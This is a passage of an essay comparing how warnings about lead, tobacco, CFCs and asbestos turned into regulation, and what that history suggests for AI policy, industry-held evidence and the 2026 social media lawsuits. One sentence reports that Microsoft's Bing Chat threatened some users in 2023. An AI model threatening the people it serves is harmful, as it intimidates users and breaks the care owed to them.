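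The other problem was the lack of unexposed children. Chen and colleagues report that in the late 1970s, 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood. Even in *Low-level environmental lead exposure in childhood and adult intellectual function*, where exposure was lower than in similar studies of the period, only five subjects had blood lead below 10 µg/dL at every test, too few to analyse separately.

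If everyone has the same exposure, the expected difference between any two groups is zero, and the formula gives an infinite sample size. In practice exposure varied, so researchers could compare children at 10 µg/dL with children at 20. On Lanphear and colleagues' curve, those groups differ by 1.9 IQ points, and detecting that difference would take about 980 children in each group. Such a study can measure the effect of going from 10 to 20, but not what the children at 10 have already lost. Researchers have to estimate that loss by extending the curve to levels at which they have data on few or no children.

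A record from before the exposure would solve this problem, but only for whatever it covers. Old ice preserved a baseline for lead in the air. Old IQ results are a poor baseline for intelligence, because raw scores in the United States rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, for reasons still debated. A loss of 2.6 points spread over decades would have looked like slightly slower improvement. Detecting a similar loss from AI would require testing people's abilities before nearly everyone uses it, and later repeating some of those tests unchanged.

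## Tobacco, lead and producers' control of the evidence

Comparing large groups of people takes money and years. For both tobacco and lead, the companies that sold the product paid for much of the research and also held evidence of their own. They delayed recognition of the harm by funding research, calling for a standard of proof that critics could not soon meet, stressing whatever was still unknown, and leaving critics to prove harm while sales continued. A company can do all four without forging a result.

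### The cigarette companies after 1953

On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the survival of their industry, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Nine days later, the firm described the link to cancer as "a serious problem of public relations". *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded the executives that supporting science would be better than shunning it.

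In January 1954 tobacco companies announced a joint research committee in full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. The advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised support for research into the question. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave grants to scientists and looked for other reasons why smokers so often got lung cancer (SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*). Such research can be sound and still help its sponsor, because every other possible cause makes the main one seem less certain.

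The council's independence was disputed. The newsletter Probe (1999) quotes a federal judge, H. Lee Sarokin, who called the council "nothing but a hoax created for public relations purposes". The council's longtime representative replied that it was a respected body that supported independent scientists at medical schools. Both could be partly right, since an honest scientist can take a grant from an organization that chose the topic for its publicity value. But an internal council memo, which Miller quotes, supports the judge. It described the most important news stories as those casting doubt on "the cause and effect theory of smoking and cancer".

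The demand for proof set a very high standard. Only an experiment that assigned people to smoke for decades could have ruled out every other explanation, and no one could ethically run it. A government doesn't need that much certainty. On a simple view of costs and benefits, it should restrict a product if

probability that the product is harmful × cost of the harm > cost of the restriction

If the harm would be ten times as bad as the restriction, a probability of harm above 10% is enough to justify restricting. Requiring near-certainty raises that threshold to perhaps 99%, and people go on smoking while the evidence accumulates. Waiting can make sense if an answer will come soon and little damage will happen in the meantime, but neither was true of smoking.

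An executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product." Three years later, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, an industry group, described the industry's strategy of nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (SourceWatch). A flat denial is risky because good studies can refute it, but doubt can persist because every study leaves something unexplained. Doll and Hill, for example, had themselves reported their puzzling result about inhaling.

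Cigarettes were already on sale, so critics had to prove that they were harmful, whereas the maker of a new drug usually has to show that it is safe before selling it. The companies protected this advantage with voluntary agreements on labels and marketing. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, prepared for a major British company, as evidence that the industry knew these agreements were ineffective and used them to head off binding rules.

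In August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that most of the big cigarette companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public. She wrote that they had known many of the facts about smoking "for at least 50 years or more" (quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids). She also found that the industry's lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, and had vetted their papers before publication (Discover's *Seven Days to Go*).

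The companies argued that they had meant the promises in the Frank Statement and kept them. Judge Kessler ordered them to publish corrective statements and to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar", according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She complained about an earlier appeals ruling that limited what else she could impose (Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

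The judgment is strong evidence that the companies knew about the harm and hid it, but it doesn't establish how long they delayed action. The US Surgeon General declared in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, only ten years after the Frank Statement. Addiction and tobacco tax revenue would probably have slowed action even if the companies had been honest.

### One laboratory for lead

The makers of leaded gasoline had taken similar steps thirty years earlier. In October 1924 tetraethyl lead killed five men from Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, and made more than 30 others seriously ill. General Motors was already paying the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under an agreement that let the industry review the results before publication. Within days of the deaths, the bureau announced that it had found no danger to the public.

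The makers of leaded gasoline suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General held a conference on the fuel that month. Critics such as Yandell Henderson wanted the makers to show that it was safe before selling any more. An executive of the Ethyl Corporation, which marketed the fuel, called it a "gift of God". Robert Kehoe, the company's medical adviser, said that policy should rest on facts, not opinions, and that sales would stop if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. This apparently generous offer meant that sales would continue unless the critics found proof.

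The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of experts, who had about seven months to investigate. They examined 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. They also warned that wider use over many years might cause chronic disease, and asked for further research at public expense. Sales resumed that year, and the government left most of the research to the industry.

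A study that small and short could hardly have detected the harm lead later did to children. If researchers had given IQ tests to 252 children, half of whom had lost 2.6 points to lead, they would have had only about a 28% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. So honest researchers can miss a real harm, and a company can then cite their result for decades.

For about forty years, much of the research on lead in people came from Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Companies that made or used tetraethyl lead paid for the research, and Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director. He asked critics to show him their data, but few had the money or factory access to collect any. Clair Patterson, an outsider, made the first serious challenge to Kehoe's idea of a normal level of lead in the body.

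No court made findings about Kehoe like Kessler's about the cigarette companies, and he may well have believed what he said. Even if he did, it would have made little difference to the delay, because there were few independent specialists to correct him. The cigarette companies needed a large campaign because other researchers had already published strong evidence, while the lead industry needed little more than one laboratory. AI developers are in some ways closer to the lead industry, because they hold the records of how people use their systems and outsiders often can't do the same research without their help.

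### Calls for evidence in AI policy

Some researchers see a similar danger in current demands for "evidence-based" AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if governments set too high a bar for evidence, they will neglect the risks that are hardest to measure. For example, developers can fairly easily train a chatbot not to make openly prejudiced statements, and testers can check the result. But the chatbot may still describe different groups in subtly different ways, which is harder to detect. Slow harms would be even harder to detect, because testers would have to follow users for years.

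Casper and colleagues also think companies have reasons not to produce the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because plaintiffs could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who broke with the company and called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

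In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to an imagined conference, largely funded by tobacco companies, where more than 10,000 health researchers discuss the effects of smoking. Casper and colleagues cite the paper's finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or received funding or awards from them. The finding shows a widespread conflict of interest, but not that any particular result is wrong. Computer scientists also have more innocent reasons to work with industry than lung specialists had to work with cigarette companies, since building useful products is a normal part of computer science.

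Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors defend the evidence-based approach in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argue that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments commit heavily to policies that address them. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible, and they support monitoring and incident reports. Their position is reasonable because a strict rule aimed at the wrong risk can be costly and hard to reverse.

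Casper and colleagues reply that these proposals are too vague to act on, and that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed industry ties. Several authors had unlisted affiliations, according to a later note that didn't name them. The ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

They also quote three calls for caution and invite readers to guess the speakers, who were a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990 and members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill in 2024. The quotations sound alike, but this is weak evidence of bad faith, because people who doubted a mistaken warning would sound the same. A better test is whether the people calling for evidence say what would change their minds and let others look for that evidence. The cigarette companies suppressed research that could have settled the question.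 Kehoe said he would accept proof of danger, but his industry controlled most of the means of finding it.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with AI, but they argue that it is also a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence sooner, such as compulsory risk assessments. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report, which uses the example of tobacco to argue for disclosure. Disclosure would have made a large difference for tobacco because the companies had incriminating files. It helps less if a company has never studied the harm, and even good independent research can come too late when the harm takes decades to appear.

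### Openness about extreme risks and slow harms

Unlike the heads of cigarette companies, the leaders of AI companies publicly warn about some of the worst things their products could do. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that named extinction as a risk from AI. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, sees such warnings as a new way to avoid regulation. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated decisions, he argues that talk of future catastrophe makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control the technology.

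His evidence is mostly about timing. Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. This sequence fits the theory, but also the simpler explanation that the executives were worried and didn't want to stop alone. Warnings of catastrophe can also lead to stricter rules for the companies, and people outside the industry had been giving such warnings for years.

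Even if the warnings are sincere, they don't show that developers would be equally open about slow harms. Developers have stronger legal reasons to keep quiet about them than about extreme harms. Nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened, but an internal study finding that current users were gradually losing skill or judgment could be very useful to those users' lawyers.

AI companies' record so far seems mixed. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study in which people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT made people lonely, as lonely people may use it more. Cigarette companies would probably have withheld a comparable result. But AI companies mostly decide which of their own studies to run and publish, and outsiders can't easily find out what is missing.

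### The social media trials of 2026

Recent lawsuits over social media provide some evidence of how technology companies behave when accused of causing a slow harm. Two of the defendants, Meta and Google, also develop AI. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent, knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said the companies had addicted her as a child and caused anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30% (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*).

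The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Jurors had seen internal Meta documents about attracting children, including the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens" (The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026)). Kessler had similarly found that cigarette companies pursued young people as "replacement smokers". Meta's documents show that it wanted young users, but not that it had measured an injury and concealed it. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)), so a higher court could still overturn the verdict.

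The companies' experts told the jury that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Kayser-Bril presents this as the old tobacco strategy, but the science on social media is much less settled than the science on smoking. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts keep rejecting the idea of addiction behind the verdicts. Nobody has shown that social media affects mental health anywhere near as much as heavy smoking affects the risk of lung cancer. A jury also decides only whether a company probably harmed one person, so its verdict is weak evidence about the average effect on millions of users.

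In a separate case, dozens of states accused Meta of hiding known risks to children from the public. Meta denied this but agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*, 2026). The deal, which needed a judge's approval, ended the trial in its second week, before any finding on whether Meta had hidden evidence. A New Mexico jury had earlier found Meta liable for harms to children, and the combined penalty there reached $942 million (The Straits Times, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*, 2026).

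Most of the later test cases also ended without a verdict. By early November, Snap had settled the second Los Angeles case just before opening statements, and the first school district due to go to trial had settled with all the companies (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). Settlements spare executives from testifying and can keep internal documents out of public view (The Straits Times, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026)).

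The big American tobacco settlement of 1998 had the opposite effect. It closed three of the industry's research and lobbying bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research (*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*), and required the companies to put millions of pages of internal documents online. Much of what historians know about the industry's strategy comes from such files. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta's deal with the states provides for an independent auditor who has "expansive access to information and resources" and is allowed to talk to the attorneys general. The auditor could tell state officials a good deal, but independent researchers would also need access to Meta's data to check for harms the company had never studied.

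## CFCs and what turned warnings into action

Governments sometimes restrict a technology before they have strong evidence of harm, and strong evidence does not reliably lead them to act. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in September 1987, six months before scientists announced firm proof that the gases were thinning the ozone layer. Britain allowed cigarette advertising on billboards until 2003, 53 years after Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer.

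### The theory of 1974

In 1973 two scientists at the University of Michigan, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets. They concluded that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades, but they knew of no large source of it there, according to Benedick's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). A year later Molina and Rowland found one in CFCs. Each chlorine atom that breaks off a CFC molecule goes through two reactions:

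Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and becomes chlorine monoxide. A free oxygen atom then turns the chlorine monoxide back into chlorine. The cycle stops when the chlorine reacts with something else, such as methane, though later reactions can free it again.

Molina and Rowland also saw that much of the harm would be committed in advance. They estimated that the two main CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, which in 1974 held only about five years' worth of production. If emissions stay constant, the amount in the air levels off when

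amount in the atmosphere = yearly emissions × average lifetime

A lifetime of 50 to 150 years would therefore mean 10 to 30 times as much CFC in the atmosphere as in 1974. Because the gases take years to rise, ozone loss would keep growing for a while after emissions fell. The calculation covered only reactions between gases, because chemists knew almost nothing about reactions on particles in the stratosphere, which later turned out to be important.

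### Spray cans first

The US Congress held hearings on CFCs before the end of 1974. In 1977 it amended the Clean Air Act so that the EPA could act on the threat without waiting for certainty, and in 1978 the agency banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential aerosols. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) values the affected products at $3 billion. It also reports a 95% fall in US CFC production, but that figure probably refers to aerosols alone, because refrigerators, foams and solvents still used the gases. Canada and several other countries adopted similar bans.

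Spray cans were easy to regulate because manufacturers could switch to other propellants. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Congress deliberately started with uses that had ready substitutes and postponed the rest.

Progress then stalled for several years. World emissions levelled off after the American ban but rose again in the early 1980s as other uses grew. The science also became less certain, and in 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the threat might be smaller than researchers had thought. The European Community, by then the largest producer, ignored UNEP's requests to set limits. Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalls finding an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

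### The ozone hole and the satellite

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that spring ozone had fallen considerably over the British Antarctic station at Halley Bay. Benedick puts the fall at about 40% since the 1960s, and Solomon, Garcia and colleagues put it at about 30% in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*. Models had predicted a global loss of only about 1% a decade. Farman and colleagues pointed out that scientists had been accepting models of a single latitude, 30° north, as estimates for the whole planet.

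The loss was so large because of reactions on particles, which the 1974 calculation had left out. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in compounds that don't attack ozone. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn these compounds into chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms. Benedick says chlorine over Antarctica had tripled, from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about 2, before anyone could see an effect on ozone. Someone who extrapolated from the early decades of CFC use would therefore have expected almost no loss. Lead, by contrast, does the most damage per microgram at the lowest levels.

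The software that processed a NASA satellite's ozone readings flagged any below 180 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick, but kept them. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data at NASA, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the software relied on 21 reference profiles, none with less than 200 units, so it could not interpret much lower readings reliably. Many accounts are therefore mostly wrong when they claim that the satellite missed the hole because its software threw away any reading that looked impossibly low. Benedick told the US Senate a version of this story, and a similar one appears in the Lawrence Hall of Science's teaching text *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*.

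Data processing was running about nine months late, so the NASA team did not see the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. They noticed the jump in flagged data, suspected a faulty instrument, and checked the readings against those from the South Pole ground station, which had reported normal ozone of about 300 units. The station's figures were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on its instrument, according to *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin 2017). Newer South Pole data agreed with the satellite, and in December 1984 the team submitted a summary of the findings to a conference scheduled for August 1985, but Farman and colleagues published first, in May 1985.

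Farman was less charitable. In an oral history interview, which a reader quotes below Gavin's post, he said that NASA was flagging some 70% of one October's data "but no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the conference summary Gavin posted supports them on this point.

Other chances to confirm the hole sooner were missed for ordinary reasons. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, asked NASA whether satellites could confirm the low ozone at Halley Bay, but his letter went to a centre that didn't handle the satellite data. The Japanese researcher Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but they attracted little notice. As with lead, a bad comparison measurement hid a real change, though here the delay was months rather than decades.

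### What the negotiators knew

The treaty process was already under way when Farman and colleagues published. Two months earlier, in March 1985, 28 countries had adopted the Vienna Convention, which authorized UNEP to start negotiating limits on CFCs but set none itself (EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*).

Those negotiations began in late 1986. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels, and the available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had fallen. Most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly because it didn't fit the theory. Two rival explanations did not involve CFCs. One attributed the hole to rising air that contained little ozone, and the other attributed it to the solar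 cycle.

Historians and participants disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the treaty. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the treaty as "spurred on by the discovery" of the hole. Militello calls the effect on the negotiations negligible, and Bhartia and McPeters write that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing. Any influence it had probably did not come mainly through public pressure. In an American poll taken around the end of 1987, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it.

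The earlier theory clearly started the treaty process and supplied its official justification. The hole probably added urgency, since negotiators could leave it out of their formal arguments and still worry about it. Benedick's account may also understate the hole's effect, because a treaty based on foresight reflects better on the people who negotiated it. The timing doesn't show how much the hole mattered, because the US government had already seen both the reports of the hole and a new international assessment of the theory when it proposed a freeze followed by cuts of 20%, 50% and 90% in November 1986.

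The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1999 (The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010)). This was not nearly enough, because even halving 1974 emissions would have let CFCs build up to 5 to 15 times their 1974 level.

The hole had a much clearer effect on later controls. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and related gases had caused both this loss and the Antarctic hole. Its findings implied that merely stabilizing chlorine would leave the hole permanent. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90.

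The Montreal Protocol was easy to tighten because it required governments to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Poorer countries got more time to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund. The fund had received $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

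### Why DuPont changed sides

CFC producers had opposed regulation since the 1970s. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, endorsed an international cap on the growth of emissions. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says this ended the industry's united opposition, and that many observers suspected DuPont of trying to create a market for its own substitutes. In 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division said, "There is an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there," meaning pounds in weight.

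DuPont had other reasons. Falkner points to the growing scientific evidence, and Militello notes that American companies risked stricter rules at home than an international treaty would impose. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* quotes Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, who thinks big Western producers also wanted protection from new competitors in countries such as India and Mexico. These motives are compatible, and whichever mattered most, DuPont expected to do better under a treaty than its rivals would.

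Substitutes for many uses of CFCs existed only in the laboratory, although people often say that CFCs were easy to restrict because substitutes already existed. DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s and patented a process for making the leading candidate in 1980, but it revived the research only in 1986, when regulation again looked likely. In 1989 it still did not expect to begin commercial production of that substitute until the end of 1990. So the prospect of regulation helped to produce the substitutes that made stricter regulation possible.

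### Converters, taxes and lawsuits

The United States began removing lead from gasoline largely because it damaged catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut exhaust emissions of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by about 90%. General Motors, which had helped to launch leaded fuel, chose to meet this requirement with catalytic converters. Lead coats the metals inside a converter and stops them from working, so the EPA required most larger filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline from 1974, in time for the first cars with converters. A separate 1973 rule reduced the lead in other gasoline to protect health.

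In 1985 the EPA used a cost-benefit analysis to justify cutting the limit on lead in gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. The agency estimated that the cut would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and save drivers about $1.1 billion on maintenance and fuel, partly because lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs. By these estimates, the rule would have been worth adopting even if lead were harmless to people.

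The agency's analysis valued the benefits to children at another $600 million, mostly for medical care and extra teaching. That figure left out most of the small IQ losses that make up the bulk of the harm. The agency also did not rely on newer evidence about adults' blood pressure, which would have added almost $6 billion. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Most poorer countries were still using it in 2002, when UNEP began its campaign, and Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021.

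Tobacco had no comparable turning point. Official reports in Britain in 1962 and the United States in 1964 told the public that smoking caused lung cancer, and warning labels and limits on advertising followed. Higher taxes also reduced smoking, since a 10% rise in price typically lowers cigarette consumption by about 4% in rich countries. For forty years individual smokers almost always lost their lawsuits, partly because juries thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In the 1990s American states sued instead, to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. A state could estimate the total cost from population statistics, so it didn't have to show which patients would have stayed healthy without cigarettes. The 1998 settlement was worth about $206 billion over 25 years, and the companies raised prices to pay for it.

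Asbestos victims could sue individually because their diseases could be traced so clearly to asbestos. In 1973 a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn an insulation worker, Clarence Borel, about the danger. Thousands of claims followed, and in 1982 the largest American producer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy protection. American asbestos use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 50,000 by the early 1990s, even though the courts had overturned most of the EPA's ban. Workplace rules and bad publicity contributed to the decline, along with the lawsuits. In Europe, national bans and then the European Union's ban played a larger role than lawsuits.

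### From warning to action

The table compares how long restriction took after the first credible warning with how long it took after the first convincing evidence of the main harm. For lead, that evidence is Needleman's 1979 study of children's teeth; for tobacco, the first results from the study of British doctors; for asbestos, Wagner's report on mesothelioma; and for CFCs, the panel of March 1988. A negative number means the restriction came before the evidence.

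| Product | First credible warning | Convincing evidence | Decisive restriction | Years from warning | Years from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1988 | 1987 | 13 | −1 |
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | 1979 | 1973 | 51 | −6 |
| Tobacco | 1950 | 1954 | 2003 | 53 | 49 |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1960 | 1999 | 101 | 39 |

The dates for lead and tobacco are too rough to rank their lags, which are close. CFCs have the shortest lag on any reasonable choice of dates. It is 36 years even if the decisive restriction is the end of legal production worldwide, which came in 2010 with a few exemptions. The equivalent lag for leaded road fuel is 99 years, and cigarettes and asbestos are still sold in much of the world.

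The last column is more surprising. Governments restricted CFCs and lead before they had convincing evidence of the main harm, but took decades to act decisively on tobacco and asbestos after they had it. This suggests that the strength of the evidence was not the main factor in how quickly governments acted. Evidence still mattered, since the theory of ozone loss was good enough to justify a treaty, and regulators in 1973 already knew that lead was a poison.

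### Weighing five explanations

Five other factors could explain why some warnings led to action sooner: a visible signal, an available substitute, a small number of producers, a cheap way to measure exposure or harm, and an interest group that gains from the restriction.

| Factor | CFCs | Leaded gasoline | Tobacco | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signal | Ozone hole, from 1985 | None at ordinary exposures | None | Signature diseases |
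| Substitute | Ready for aerosols, in development for other uses | Ethyl alcohol, tested by 1933 | None for most smokers | Ready for many uses by the 1970s |
| Few producers | About 15 | Yes | Yes, in most countries | Few mining companies, many product makers |
| Cheap measurement | Gas levels in the air | Blood tests, from about 1970 | Interviews and death records | Death records |
| Group that gains | DuPont and other large producers | Makers of cars with converters | Governments, from taxes | Claimants and makers of substitutes |

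The best-supported explanation for why warnings led to action is that a powerful interest group stood to gain, mostly because of the timing within each case. The Montreal Protocol followed DuPont's change of position by about a year, and the first American limits on lead in gasoline came about three years after car makers turned to catalytic converters. The split over CFCs also fits this explanation, since the United States and Europe had access to the same science and substitutes, but European producers depended more on exports and resisted longer. However, American law also made it easier to act without certainty, which may account for some of the difference. The American aerosol ban of 1978 went ahead over producers' objections, so a powerful group that gains isn't always necessary for a product like hairspray with a cheap replacement.

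A substitute probably comes next, but it is not enough by itself. Ethyl alcohol performed almost as well as lead in 1933, yet lead stayed in gasoline for decades. Substitutes seem to matter most when a powerful company wants to sell them.

The evidence that cheap measurement helps turn warnings into action is mixed. Researchers could study smoking with little more than interviews and death records, yet decisive action still took half a century. Measurement was more useful once regulation had begun, because blood tests showed that cutting lead in gasoline worked, and air samples can reveal whether countries are keeping their promises on CFCs.

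A visible sign of harm seems to matter less in prompting action than its reputation suggests. Asbestos had identifiable victims and took the longest to prompt action, while the most famous sign, the ozone hole, appeared after the treaty process had begun. Having few producers may not make action more likely either. One defection can end their resistance, as DuPont's did, but a small group also finds it easier to resist together, as the cigarette companies did after 1953.

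Four cases can't support this ranking with any confidence. Five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can show at most four of them. A factor may also match the outcome by luck. Suppose each factor were present or absent in each case by the toss of a coin and had no effect on speed. The chance that a particular factor would be present for CFCs and absent for the other three is 1 in 16, so the chance that at least one of the five would fit this pattern is

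1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 28%

The chance rises to 49% if a factor shared only by CFCs and lead also counts as a success. Other differences, such as nicotine addiction or how much of the economy depended on the product, could also explain the lags.

Comparing countries would provide many more cases. Almost every country phased out leaded gasoline between the 1980s and 2021, and all had access to the same substitutes and much the same published evidence. Researchers could check whether countries acted sooner once they were importing many cars with catalytic converters, and whether they acted later if they owned refineries that would be expensive to upgrade. For AI, the ranking is at most a reason to ask which companies would profit from limits on a gradual harm, as well as how to prove that the harm is happening.

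## False alarms and the choice of cases

People remember lead, asbestos, tobacco and CFCs because the warnings about them turned out to be right, which is also the only reason the gaps between warning and restriction count as delays. These four histories would be the same whether half of all such warnings had been true or only one in a hundred, so they can show what happens when people ignore a true warning, but not how likely a new one is to be true. This is a serious objection to using them as precedents for AI, where the slow harms are still hypotheses.

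The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection had the same weakness. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary but found no suitable ones, so they left false alarms out. The agency gave this gap as one reason for publishing a second volume in 2013. A chapter in that volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as genuine.

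### Eighty-eight accusations

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Where there were none, they turned to national agencies and then to journal articles.

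A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means a probability of 67% to 95%.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
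| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a 1976 American programme to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, a long American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a leaf disease returned. The swine flu programme did the most damage. The epidemic never came, but some 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated.

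Officials expected swine flu and the corn disease to strike within months, so only the false alarms about saccharin and irradiated food concerned anything like a slow, diffuse harm.

### Who decided what was false

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figure of four out of 88 measures how often accusations of over-regulation were right, not how often warnings prove false. The figure could be low because the accusers were careless. For 27 of the cases, Hansen and Tickner cite a single list, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which was meant to show that scares over trivial risks divert resources from real ones. Critics had also dismissed warnings about three of the four standard cases, since the 88 include asbestos in schools, lung cancer from second-hand smoke, and the destruction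 of the ozone layer.

Lists of accusations also leave out false alarms that nobody complained about. If a government bans a harmless chemical that has a cheap substitute, hardly anyone has a reason to pay for the research that would show that it is harmless.

The 32 unsettled cases affect the share of false alarms even more. Of the 64 real, false and unsettled cases combined, 6% are false alarms if every unsettled risk proves real, and 56% if none does. Harmlessness is also hard to establish. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The cigarette companies exploited the difficulty of proving harm, and a study that requires strong evidence of safety before counting a case as a false alarm has a similar bias in the other direction.

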